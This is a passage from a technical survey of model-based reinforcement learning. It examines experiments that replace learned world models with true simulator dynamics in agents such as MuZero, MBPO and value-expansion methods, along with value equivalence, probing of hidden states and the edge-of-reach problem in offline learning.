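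In this test, Agima follows a single line of actions and doesn't compare alternatives, so swapping in a true image after each proposed action is much like letting it act one step at a time. The scores are close to those in the last row. The gain therefore measures how much Agima's score drops when it chooses five moves without seeing a real image in between, not how well it could plan with a perfect model. Agima also trained with real images as its context, so its own predictions may be unlike its training inputs as well as inaccurate, and the swap removes both problems.

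Agima never trained with blank images, so switching to them does more than remove information. In the maze, Agima succeeded 8% of the time with blank images, while the agent trained without images succeeded 23% of the time. So about 15 of the 32 percentage points Agima lost are probably due to substitution-induced shift.

Comparing alternatives can help even when the predictions are imperfect. A version of Agima trained on the same episodes learned to imagine two complete plans before choosing one, with no real feedback until the end. On 8×8 Pacman levels with four pieces of food, designed so that going for the nearest food first is fatal, success rose from 22% to 54%. On Sokoban levels with hidden dead ends, it rose from 22% to 60% with two boxes but fell from 27% to 24% with four. The true-image test covered only the version that follows a single plan, so it is unclear whether the four-box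 agent needed better predictions or better plans to compare.

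## Learned models whose internal states match nothing in the environment

Agima predicts images, so an experimenter can replace its predictions with real images. MuZero's model predicts a hidden, or latent, state, which is a list of numbers, and the simulator has no matching list to replace it with. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the agent as free to invent whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate. Two MuZero agents could therefore play equally well with quite different hidden states, neither of which would be the true one.

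### What value equivalence requires

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal definition of a model that is correct only where planning needs it to be. It rests on the Bellman update, which estimates the value of a state by looking one step ahead:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\big]$$

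The policy $\pi$ chooses the action $A$, the model supplies the reward and the next state $S'$, and $v$ is any function that gives each state a number. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and set of functions if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets. Larger sets rule out more models, and when the sets include all possible policies and functions, only a perfect model is value equivalent to the environment.

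*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) loosened the requirement. A model is properly value equivalent if each policy in the set has the same value function in the model as in the environment. Many models can meet this condition even when the set contains every policy, and an optimal policy for any of them is also optimal in the environment.

Suppose an agent starts in a hall. Going left leads to a green room, where any move earns 10 points and ends the game. Going right leads to a blue room, where any move earns 4. A lamp is on or off throughout the game and has no effect. The discount is 0.9, so the hall is worth 9 to an agent that goes left.

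| Real state | Hidden state in model A | Hidden state in model B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, lamp on | (0, 1) | 5 | 9 |
| Hall, lamp off | (0, 0) | 5 | 9 |
| Green room, lamp on | (1, 1) | −2 | 10 |
| Green room, lamp off | (1, 0) | −2 | 10 |
| Blue room, lamp on | (2, 1) | 3 | 4 |
| Blue room, lamp off | (2, 0) | 3 | 4 |

Both models predict the right rewards after every sequence of actions, so every policy has the correct value in both. The formal definition compares models that share a set of states. For models that encode states differently, the comparison has to start from the same observation and follow the same actions. An experimenter who wants to give model B the "true" state after a left turn should use −2, but only because B's own value function happens to assign 10 points to −2.

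A model can predict impossible moves and still give correct values. Grimm and colleagues randomly picked a properly value-equivalent model of Four Rooms, a small grid world, and found that its trajectories contained many diagonal steps, which the real grid does not allow. The errors balanced out under every policy. Planning with this model gives an optimal policy, although someone who checked only its transitions would call it badly wrong.

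Grimm and colleagues showed that a simplified version of MuZero's loss limits the value error for a single policy, the one that collects the data. But their guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for every deterministic policy, because any policy left out might be the only optimal one. Adding a loss for stored past policies slightly improved MuZero's performance across 57 Atari games.

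*λ-models* (2023) proves that in random environments, MuZero's joint training of model and value function leads to a biased solution, even if the true environment is among the models the agent could learn. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, found the same weakness in a wider family of losses and proposed corrections. This bias comes from the training objective, so more data would not remove it.

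### Comparing predicted and real returns

With no true hidden state to substitute, experimenters have used four workarounds. The simplest compares rewards, which have the same meaning in the model and the environment:

1. Encode the observation of a real state and choose a sequence of $h$ actions.
2. Apply the actions in the learned model and add up the discounted predicted rewards.
3. Apply the same actions in the simulator, from the same state, and add up the real rewards.
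4. Take the absolute difference.

Jinke He and colleagues call the result the value prediction error in *What model does MuZero learn?*:

$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\right|$$

Here $r$ is a real reward and $\hat r$ a predicted one. The error for a whole policy is the absolute value of the average signed difference over the sequences that the policy would choose. Overestimates and underestimates can therefore cancel, so a model can have a small error for a policy while being wrong about most of the individual sequences. Neither measure uses the value function.

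They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They saved each agent at many points in training, which made three tests possible.

The first test measured how well the models predict the returns of MuZero's own behaviour, including its search. The errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest tested, 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. The models had been trained to predict that far ahead, so they were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their data.

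For the second test, the experimenters tried every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and 4 in the other two games, or 256 per state in each game. The model's error was larger on sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to grow clearer with training, possibly because the policy became more deterministic and tried fewer alternatives.

The third test paired the model from one point in training with the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. This limits planning, because a search cannot find a better policy if the model gives that policy the wrong value. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for good and bad policies to earn different rewards. It was stronger over 50 steps, though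 the models had not been trained to predict that far ahead. The starting states always came from the model's own point in training, so the test did not cover states that only a later policy would reach.

This workaround measures the size of the prediction error but not whether the error changes the agent's choice. Suppose two sequences earn 5 and 4 points. A model that predicts 15 and 14 is off by 10 on each but still ranks them correctly. A model that predicts 4.4 and 4.6 is off by only 0.6 on each but ranks them in the wrong order, so the agent picks the worse one. The measured error also combines errors from the encoder, transition model and reward predictor, so it does not show which of them is at fault.

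### Encoding the real outcome

The second workaround does change the agent's inputs. The experimenter carries out the actions in a copy of the simulator, collects each resulting observation and passes them through the agent's own encoder. The encoded state then replaces the predicted one as the input to the value function and policy prior. MuZero's encoder often needs several past frames, so the final observation alone may not be enough. The swap is simpler in some goal-image planners. For example, the oracle in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* encodes only the last frame.

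The encoded state is not necessarily what the transition model should have predicted. In model B, the encoder might give −2 for the green room while the transition model predicts −1, and the value function might assign 10 points to both. The swap would then change the hidden state without correcting anything. If later components work better with one kind of state than the other, the swap also causes substitution-induced shift.

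de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, found such a mismatch in agents for Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They encoded every real state along a successful run, then encoded only the first state and let the transition model predict the rest from the same actions. The two paths lay in completely different regions of the hidden space, and this happened repeatedly across experiments. Nothing in MuZero's loss forces them to coincide.

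Yet the mismatch did little harm over short stretches of prediction. When the experimenters "blindfolded" the agents by showing them the real state only once every 10 steps, all of them still solved the task. A version with an extra loss that pulled predicted states towards encoded ones still solved it with one observation every 200 steps, the full length of an episode, though only a single run tested this. The extra loss also sped up learning in Mountain Car but did not help in Cart Pole. It would make encoded outcomes a better substitute for predicted ones, but training with it changes the agent that the experimenter set out to diagnose.

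Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, turned the same comparison into a score called latent rollout consistency. It measures how much the predicted states account for variation in the encoded states, and a perfect match scores 100%. They tested three designs on simple control tasks. DreamerV3, which learns its policy inside a model trained to reconstruct observations, and TD-MPC2 could both earn high rewards despite very low consistency.

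A controlled test with a simulated cart and pole shows why a low consistency score has no single explanation. Adding noise to the true transitions lowered both consistency and reward. When the transitions were exact but the encoder was noisy, consistency could collapse while reward stayed high. The test's standard for consistency is also stricter than value equivalence, because it requires the hidden state to preserve the entire real state. Model B would fail it because it leaves out the lamp.

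### Searching in the simulator

The third workaround applies the encoding throughout the search tree. Each node stores a copy of the simulator's state. To expand the tree, the experimenter takes an action in that copy, records the true reward, encodes the new observation and computes a value and policy prior from that encoding. The search then backs up the returns as usual. Unlike the fixed sequences above, this swap lets the agent choose different actions, so it measures the effect on the score.

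Swapping in the simulator corrects the transitions and rewards together and replaces every predicted hidden state with an encoded one, so a gain could come from any of these changes. The value function can also keep the agent from benefiting from the swap. The breadth-first search described earlier failed even in the simulator, but it still relied on learned values.

Jinke He and colleagues removed that complication in a planning test. Where the search would normally call the value network, they estimated the value with random actions, carried out in whichever model the search was using. They ran the search with the learned model and with the true one, each with MuZero's policy prior and with a uniform prior that treats all actions alike. These are the results for the learned model:

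| Task | With a uniform prior | With MuZero's policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree, far below the true model | Beat the policy prior alone |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Beat the policy prior alone |
| Breakout | Failed completely | Did not beat the policy prior alone |

Even where planning with the learned model improved on the policy prior alone, planning with the true model improved on it much more. The policy prior also mattered more with the learned model than with the true one, except in Breakout. As the search budget grew, the gap between the two priors closed quickly with the true model but not with the learned one, so the prior must do more than speed up the search.

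The likely reason is that the prior keeps the search on actions for which the model is accurate. The experimenters checked this in Cart Pole and found that, early in training, the model's errors along the simulated paths were smaller with the policy prior than with the uniform one. Suppose a model is off by 0.1 on the sequences the agent usually takes and by 2 on all others. A search that spends 95% of its simulations on the usual sequences has an average error of about 0.2, while one that divides its simulations equally between the two groups has an average error of 1.05.

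Swapping in a simulator while keeping the policy prior would correct only the smaller error, and could make the model look nearly perfect. Hamrick and colleagues got a small median gain of about 2 points from the simulator, but their model could still be badly wrong about most actions. Repeating the swap with a uniform prior would expose those errors, although it would also test the agent on choices it rarely faces.

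The planning test was harder on the learned model than normal MuZero search. Its random actions produced the kind of sequence on which the model is least accurate. In Lunar Lander, the planning horizon was 128 steps, but the model had been trained to predict only 10. MuZero normally avoids such long rollouts by using its value network, so the complete failures do not show that its model is useless in ordinary play.

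### A model that mainly improves the representation

If planning with the model can improve the policy so little, MuZero's success needs another explanation. Jinke He and colleagues speculate that learning the model gives the network a better internal representation from which to compute values and policies. The Procgen results fit this idea, since learning a five-step model without planning accounted for nearly two-thirds of MuZero's lead over Q-learning.

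But the planning test does not isolate the effect of the representation. It included no agent that learned the same representation without search, or that searched equally well with a poorer representation. The policy prior also learned from searches through the model, so its strength comes partly from planning. Throughout training, MuZero with its normal search scored substantially higher than its policy prior alone, although the value network may have supplied much of that gain. Three deterministic games are also a narrow basis for a claim about MuZero in general.

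### Decoding and probing the hidden states

The fourth workaround is to translate the hidden states into something a person can check. The experimenter trains a decoder to turn them into images, or a probe to read off quantities such as position and speed, and compares the output with the simulator's own images or values.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) decoded the hidden states of agents for 9×9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. In the board games, the decoded positions were still accurate after a few predicted moves but had blurred by the twentieth. In the Atari games, the predictions stayed close to the real game for only about five steps, the length used in training.

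The decoder also showed which states the Gomoku search was evaluating. Some nodes in the tree came from placing a stone on an occupied point, and others from continuing after a player had won. The decoded images of these states were blurry, but the values remained accurate for about 10 moves beyond the end of the game. The search could therefore get the right answer using a state that matched no legal position.

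This decoder trained together with the agent and may have changed it. The Ms. Pac-Man agent scored higher with a decoder than without one (4,529 versus 3,733), but the Breakout agent scored lower (359 versus 383). Guei and colleagues regard the overall effect on play as insignificant.

Their Breakout agents also show that an agent can play well without producing clear images. With a low weight on the decoder's loss, the agent scored 384 even though its images were mostly wrong. The higher weight used in the main study gave much better images and a score of 359. A blurry image may simply mean that the decoder's loss had too little weight, or that the hidden state leaves out something irrelevant to the score.

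A probe can also miss a real fault. In Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's controlled test, probes recovered the encoded states perfectly even though noise in the transitions lowered the reward, because the probes tested how the agent encoded the present, not how it predicted the future. In the trained agents, probes recovered positions well but velocities less accurately, especially for agents that worked from images. This suggests one likely source of prediction errors, since a model that starts with the wrong velocity will soon predict the wrong position.

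Guei and colleagues argue that planning makes up for inaccurate hidden states because the search averages many values. In Go, the average over several predicted states was much closer to its target than single values were, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled. In Pong, averaging made no difference, which suggests the errors mostly had the same sign. But the target was the same value network's output for the encoded real states, not the true return. The test therefore shows that predicted and encoded states lead to similar values, but it cannot detect errors the value network makes on both.

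Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku, but play in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man got worse once searches reached thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues suggest that accumulated value errors caused the decline. They did not repeat these searches in the simulator, so the predicted states may not be the cause. In Minipacman, very large searches lowered the score even with perfect transitions.

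### When the model and the value function disagree

An experimenter without a simulator can still check whether the agent's components agree with each other. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, estimate the value of the same state several times, using a different number of predicted steps each time:

$$\hat v^k(s) = \hat r_1 + \gamma \hat r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}\hat r_k + \gamma^k\,\hat v(\hat s_k)$$

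With $k=0$, the estimate comes from the value function alone. Larger values of $k$ rely more on the model. If the model and value function are both correct, all the estimates are equal, so a nonzero standard deviation across them indicates that at least one of the two is wrong.

Filos and colleagues tested this on five Procgen games with Muesli, an agent whose model resembles MuZero's. The estimates agreed closely on training levels and less well on unseen ones. As the number of training levels increased, disagreement on the unseen levels fell and scores on them rose. Disagreement therefore tracks generalization, and measuring it doesn't require an oracle or an interpretation of the hidden states.

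Comparing value estimates with and without lookahead can't show which component is wrong. In the game with the coloured rooms, an agent that goes left should estimate the hall at 9 with or without one step of lookahead. If the transition model wrongly predicts the blue room, the one-step estimate drops to $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$. If the model correctly predicts the green room but the value function rates that room at 4, the estimate is also 3.6. A second step would separate these two cases because the game then gives its reward, but in a longer game the reward that separates them may come long after the model's predictions stop being useful.

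The components' estimates can also agree and all be wrong, as happens if the model predicts the blue room and the value function rates the hall at 3.6. Filos and colleagues note that training on real experience guards against this. That protection is weaker on an unseen level, where the agent has no experience to correct its estimates.

### True coordinates in place of a learned code

For some models, an experimenter can choose a true state and train the transition model to use it. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cloning Deterministic Worlds* for models that predict what a person sees while walking through a fixed 3D maze. The standard model predicted changes in a code learned from images. An oracle version with the same architecture used the walker's true position and heading instead. The oracle's predicted images stayed almost perfect over long sequences, while the standard model's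 errors grew quickly.

Xia and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is the representation, not the dynamics model. The experiment does show that the same kind of dynamics model can learn this maze when it has suitable inputs. But the coordinates always show where the walker is, while a single image sometimes doesn't, because two walls of the same colour can look identical from different places. Xia and colleagues point out this difference. Part of the oracle's advantage may therefore come from knowing the location, rather than from a better arrangement of the same information.

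They also tried to improve the learned code without using the coordinates. Their method keeps the codes of nearby moments close together, spreads the codes of different trajectories apart and gives the encoder several recent frames. In the larger maze, it reduced a probe's error from 0.106 to 0.058 when reading the walker's position and heading. Predictions improved with all three dynamics models they tried, which supports their view that the representation matters. But the extra frames may account for some of the gain, and a large gap to the oracle remained.

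Every test used the same map as training, with no rewards and no planner, so the study cannot show how much a better representation would help an agent choose its actions. Running the same swap on MuZero would mean retraining its transition model, policy prior and value function to use coordinates. The result would show how well the new agent plays with coordinates, but not which component caused the original agent to fail.

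## Perfect dynamics during training in Dyna-style and value-expansion agents

Plain Dyna-style and value-expansion agents do not use their model once training ends, so experimenters have to swap in the true dynamics during training. The swap then also changes what the rest of the agent learns. Suppose a walking robot's learned model wrongly predicts that long strides end in a fall. From these predictions, the Q-function learns low values for long strides, so the policy avoids them, the robot collects no real data about them, and the model's error persists. If experimenters replace the model with the simulator, long strides succeed in the generated data. The Q-function then learns higher values for them, the policy tries them, and the real data changes too. By the end of training, the robot trained with the simulator differs from the one trained with the learned model in its data, its training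 targets and every component that learned from either.

### Two ways to learn from a model

Vladimir Feinberg and colleagues introduced value expansion in *Model-Based Value Estimation for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Starting from a state $s_0$, the current policy acts in the model for $H$ steps. The estimated value of $s_0$ then combines predicted rewards with a learned value, like the estimates that Filos and colleagues compared:

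$$V^H(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \hat r_t + \gamma^H\,\hat V(\hat s_H)$$

The Q-function still trains on real transitions. For a stored action $a$ that led from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the target for $Q(s,a)$ is

$$y = r + \gamma V^H(s')$$

With $H=0$, this is the ordinary target of a model-free agent.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point at every step forever and the discount is 0.9. Every state is worth 10 points, but the value function estimates 5 for all of them. With five correctly predicted steps, the estimate is $4.10 + 0.59 \times 5 = 7.05$, so the error falls from 5 to 2.95. If the model wrongly predicts that the rewards stop after two steps, the estimate is $1.90 + 2.95 = 4.85$, which is worse than the estimate of 5 without a model.

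*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion* (2018) gives the general rule that, with an accurate model, $H$-step expansion multiplies the squared error of the target by $\gamma^{2H}$. Errors in the model counteract this gain. This assumes the value function is as accurate at the end of the rollout as at the start. At a discount of 0.9, five steps remove about 65% of the squared error. At 0.99, five steps remove only 10%, and thirty steps remove 45%.

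Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) is the Dyna-style algorithm of Janner and colleagues. In full, its loop has five steps:

1. Train an ensemble of neural networks on all the real transitions so far to predict the next state and the reward.
2. Take an action in the real environment and store the result.
3. Pick stored states at random and run the current policy from each of them for $k$ steps in the model, with a randomly chosen network making each prediction. Store these transitions separately.
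4. Update the Q-function and policy 20 to 40 times on the generated data, using Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a popular model-free algorithm.
5. Return to the second step, retraining the ensemble at regular intervals.

*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that the stored real experience in this loop determines both where the model is accurate and which states rollouts start from. An oracle is accurate everywhere, but its rollouts still start from states the agent has already visited and end after $k$ steps.

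On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, Janner and colleagues also gave SAC a similarly large number of updates without generated data. SAC still could not match MBPO, so the model was contributing to MBPO's performance. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps trained a worse policy than shorter ones, even though Janner and colleagues judged the model accurate enough for rollouts that long.

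Their first bound for $k$-step rollouts was best at $k=0$, which means using no rollouts, because it assumed the worst about how the model's error grows as the policy changes. They then measured that growth and found it was slower for models trained on more data. A revised bound using the measured error allows longer rollouts if the error is low enough. If model error is what keeps rollouts short, a perfect model should permit longer rollouts and produce better agents.

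### Imagined rollouts with true and fitted dynamics

Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues (2016), in *Continuous Deep Q-Learning with Model-based Acceleration*, had tried perfect dynamics three years earlier. Their Q-learning agent controlled simulated robots and trained partly on imagined rollouts of 5 or 10 steps, which started from states in its real experience. To find out how much such rollouts could help at best, they first generated them with the simulator:

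| Task | Episodes without rollouts | Episodes with true rollouts | Best score without | Best score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (move an arm to a target) | 740 | 450 | −0.488 | −0.448 |
| Canada2d (hit a ball with a stick) | 1,970 | 570 | −6.23 | −5.89 |
| Cheetah (run) | 580 | 590 | 7.00 | 7.36 |

Each episode count is the number of episodes an agent took to come within 5% of its own best score. The Cheetah agent therefore took about as long with the rollouts as without them, but reached a higher score. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the saving in the other two tasks comes partly from how episodes are counted. A transition from the simulator is as good as a real one, but it does not count towards the number of real episodes.

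Gu and colleagues also let a planner with perfect dynamics, supplied by the simulator, choose the actions in half of the real episodes. With this planner and no imagined rollouts, the number of episodes needed fell to 670 in Reacher and 1,580 in Canada2d but rose to 1,080 in Cheetah. They suggest that a Q-learning agent must try bad actions as well as good ones to learn which are better. The perfect model was therefore much more useful for generating varied practice than for demonstrating good behaviour.

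With fitted dynamics, the benefit of the rollouts depended on the type of model. On a version of Reacher with one fixed target, a neural-network model eliminated the benefit. Simple linear models, refitted every five episodes to the latest data, made learning two to five times as data-efficient in Reacher and in a gripping task. Gu and colleagues think the neural network needed more data to learn the dynamics than the agent needed to learn a good policy. But the linear models work only if episodes start from similar positions, so they do not extend easily to more varied tasks.

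### Exact dynamics in value expansion

Value expansion raised a similar question, because Dyna-style agents with simpler targets were outperforming it in practice. The usual explanation was model error that builds up over the rollout. *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* (Palenicek, Lutter and Peters, 2022) tested this by replacing the learned dynamics with Brax, a physics simulator fast enough to run inside the training loop. The five tasks were balancing a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart, and controlling the Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah robots. The horizons ranged from 1 to 30 steps, with plain SAC as the baseline and five seeds for each version.

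With the simulator, longer horizons mostly helped up to 5 or 10 steps, then the improvement levelled off. With learned dynamics, horizons above 3 or 5 steps reduced performance in every task except the pendulum, and the agent could not solve HalfCheetah at 30 steps. Palenicek and colleagues concluded that more accurate models would make value expansion more efficient, but that long horizons would bring limited benefit.

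They later became more pessimistic, first in a 2023 ICLR paper and then in a longer study, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024). The longer study ran the same five tasks with nine seeds and horizons from 0 to 30, and tested two uses of the expanded estimate. *Critic expansion* uses it as the training target for the Q-function, as above. *Actor expansion* uses it to improve the policy directly, by calculating how a small change in the policy would change the return over the whole rollout.

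Every version reached its peak by a horizon of 5. For critic expansion, perfect dynamics raised the final score by at most about 20% over both SAC and the learned model, and sped up learning somewhat. In many individual tasks, the learning curves for learned and perfect dynamics were hard to tell apart. For actor expansion, perfect dynamics did not improve the final score, and the agent learned slightly faster with the learned model. Long horizons often made learning unstable with both learned and perfect dynamics.

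They also compared both methods with Retrace, which expands the target without a model. Retrace uses sequences of real transitions from the agent's memory, so it has no model error. Because older policies chose the actions in those sequences, it gives less weight to actions that the current policy is unlikely to repeat. Retrace performed about as well as critic expansion with a learned model, was more stable at long horizons and ran up to 15 times as fast at a horizon of 5. In four small Atari-like games, neither Retrace nor critic expansion with the simulator improved on an ordinary Q-learning agent.

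Because the horizon stopped helping even with perfect dynamics, accumulated model error cannot explain the plateau. Palenicek and colleagues looked for other causes:

- *Noisier targets.* The targets varied far more at long horizons, because SAC's policy chooses actions at random. But the plateau remained when they averaged up to 30 rollouts per target, and also when they used an algorithm with a deterministic policy.
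- *Unstable gradients.* In HalfCheetah, the gradients for actor expansion exploded at horizons of 3 or more with the simulator, and of 20 or more with the learned model. This probably explains some of its failures. The gradients for critic expansion looked normal.
- *The discount.* Changing it did not remove the plateau, though they tested this only on the pendulum.

They conclude that something other than model accuracy must be the bottleneck. This is well supported for the learned models they tested, but it depends on how accurate those models were. In 2022, the learned model failed badly on HalfCheetah at long horizons, and Palenicek and colleagues expected better models to help. In the later study, the learned model was already close to the simulator in most tasks, so there was little error for perfect dynamics to remove. They accept that a poor model can still do harm.

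The 20% is also a one-at-a-time gain, so exact dynamics might become more valuable once someone finds and removes the other bottleneck.

In one of their measurements, the average target in states from the agent's memory was almost the same at every horizon. This suggests that the Q-function already estimated the current policy's return well on average, in which case a better model couldn't improve the estimate much. However, errors in opposite directions could cancel in the average, and the measurements for each task came from a single training run.

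To check the targets, Palenicek and colleagues simulated returns over 300 steps, which are close to the true values. Swapping in those returns as the Q-function's training targets would take a lot of computation, but it would show whether more accurate targets of any kind speed up learning. If they did not, the remaining possible causes would include exploration, the way the policy learns from the Q-function, and the network's ability to keep learning. None of the experiments replaced any of these with something better.

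### MBPO with a perfect model

Palenicek and colleagues left out Dyna-style agents because they thought a perfect model would obviously help such agents. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) found the benefit less reliable. It compared SAC with a version of MBPO that uses one-step rollouts. MBPO matched or beat SAC on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, the benchmark that established MBPO's reputation. But on six of 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine, MBPO never improved on a random policy, while SAC learned normally. A second Dyna-style algorithm, Aligned Latent Models, failed the same way.

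The learned models were poor in the tasks where MBPO failed. On the agent's own training data, their prediction error settled below 25% in all the Gym tasks, above 25% in the failing humanoid and quadruped tasks, and above 100% in the failing hopper tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried 174 combinations of settings across 441 runs, and none worked consistently.

They then modified the simulator so that it could start from any stored state, and used it to generate MBPO's one-step rollouts. They tested this on six Control Suite tasks, including some where ordinary MBPO had done well. The perfect model let MBPO learn in tasks where it had failed completely, so errors in the learned model were a cause of failure. But in four of the six tasks, MBPO with the perfect model still did not consistently learn faster than SAC.

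This shortfall can't come from errors in the generated data, and further tests on MBPO with its learned model did not fully explain it. Limiting extreme Q-values with layer normalization, a standard way of rescaling a network's internal signals, helped only partly. Resetting the predictive model every 20,000 steps made no difference. Resetting the policy and Q-function at the same interval let MBPO beat ordinary SAC on the quadruped tasks, which suggests that those networks had lost some of their ability to learn. But SAC with the same resets outperformed MBPO with resets on most tasks.

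MBPO's many updates per real step are another possible cause. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil say that SAC makes one update per step and MBPO makes twenty, but their list of settings gives twenty for both, so it is unclear whether the number of updates could account for the difference.

In their follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) repaired the learned model instead of replacing it. They began with humanoid-stand, a task in which a simulated human has to stand up. They trained MBPO's model on replayed experience from a successful SAC agent, so that a failing policy could not degrade the training data. Even then, the model predicted rewards near zero for states where the actual rewards were much higher.

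They traced this to training one network to predict both states and rewards with a single loss. The loss adds up all the errors, so the outputs with the largest values dominate it. In a squared-error loss, for example, a 10% error in a speed change of 5 adds 0.25, while predicting 0 for a reward of 0.1 adds only 0.01. About 95% of the Q-function's training data was synthetic, so the false rewards far outnumbered the real ones and the Q-values collapsed. Rescaling the outputs to similar ranges before training fixed the reward predictions.

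The other fault was in the transitions. MBPO's model, like many others, predicts the change from one state to the next. In humanoid-stand, this made the model very uncertain and its synthetic transitions erratic. Predicting the next state directly reduced the uncertainty.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested every combination of the two repairs on seven Control Suite tasks where MBPO had failed. (The earlier study had counted six such tasks.)

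| Outputs | Model predicts the change in state | Model predicts the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Original scale | Close to a random policy | Close to a random policy |
| Rescaled | Modest improvement | Strong learning in five of seven tasks |

Neither repair helped much without the other, so their interaction is strongly positive. With both, MBPO outperformed SAC on three humanoid and two quadruped tasks and kept its good results on Gym. The repairs also got two methods related to MBPO to work on humanoid-stand, where both had failed with the original model even though they tried to reject synthetic data when the model was uncertain. Some diagnostic measurements come from a single seed, but the final comparison with SAC used six seeds per task.

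The perfect model in the earlier study could not have isolated either fault. It corrected rewards and transitions together, so the comparison showed that the learned model as a whole was harmful, but not that its reward output had collapsed. The repairs isolated the faults because each changed only one aspect of the model's training.

The repaired MBPO still failed on two hopper tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil blame a touch sensor whose readings jump when the foot hits the ground, because the model predicts these jumps badly. Without the sensor, the repaired MBPO matched SAC on hopper-stand but not on hopper-hop. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which MBPO did worse than SAC on hopper even with perfect transitions from the simulator. Removing the sensor also changes what the policy and Q-function receive, so the improvement may not come entirely from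 better predictions. The follow-up study did not include a perfect model, which would have shown how much prediction error remained after the repairs.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline learning, an agent that learns well with an imperfect model can fail when given perfect dynamics. Anya Sims and colleagues showed this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents follow MBPO, with a fixed dataset supplying both the model's training data and the starting states for short rollouts. The usual theory treats this as ordinary reinforcement learning in an approximate environment, so it attributes any loss of performance to the model's errors. Most methods therefore subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model seems uncertain.

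Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics in MOBILE, the strongest of these earlier methods, and in their own method, RAVL. The scores are averages over six seeds on datasets of differing quality, and a score of 100 is about expert level:

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned | MOBILE, true | RAVL, learned | RAVL, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
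| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

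With true dynamics, MOBILE's average fell from 96.7 to 38.5. MOBILE collapsed on five of the nine datasets but did about as well as before on two of the HalfCheetah datasets.

The cause is how short rollouts end. Suppose the dataset covers positions 0 to 10 on a line, an action moves the agent by at most 1, and rollouts last two steps. A rollout from 10 can go to 11 and then to 12. The agent acts from 11, so its training data includes a transition that starts there. But 12 can only be the last state of a rollout, so no transition starts from it. Sims and colleagues call a state like 12 *edge-of-reach*, meaning that some policy can reach it at the last step of a rollout but none can reach it sooner.

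The Q-learning update uses the value of 12 to correct the value of 11, but nothing corrects the value of 12. If that value starts 50 points too high and the discount is 0.99, the value of moving from 11 to 12 becomes 49.5 points too high, and the value of moving from 10 to 11 about 49 points too high. The policy then heads for 12. One network computes all these values, so raising the estimate for 11 can also raise the estimate for 12, and the values can grow without limit. Perfect dynamics do not help, because the simulator correctly moves the agent to 12 but the rollout stops there.

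When Sims and colleagues trained an agent on one Walker2d dataset with the learned model and no penalty, its estimated values rose above $10^{10}$. At a discount of 0.99, actual returns of that size would require rewards of about $10^8$ per step. The rewards in the model averaged 3.96, the same as in the real environment, so exaggerated rewards cannot explain the inflated values.

Sims and colleagues then tested the explanation in a toy world where the agent moves on a plane. They trained it on 10-step rollouts instead of full 30-step episodes, using exact dynamics. The agent improved at first, then began to aim for edge-of-reach states, and finally ignored the reward. When they inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states only, the agent learned successfully, although this changed the values of just 0.4% of the states in training. This oracle substitution, which changes the value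 function only where it should matter if the explanation is right, is the strongest evidence in the study.

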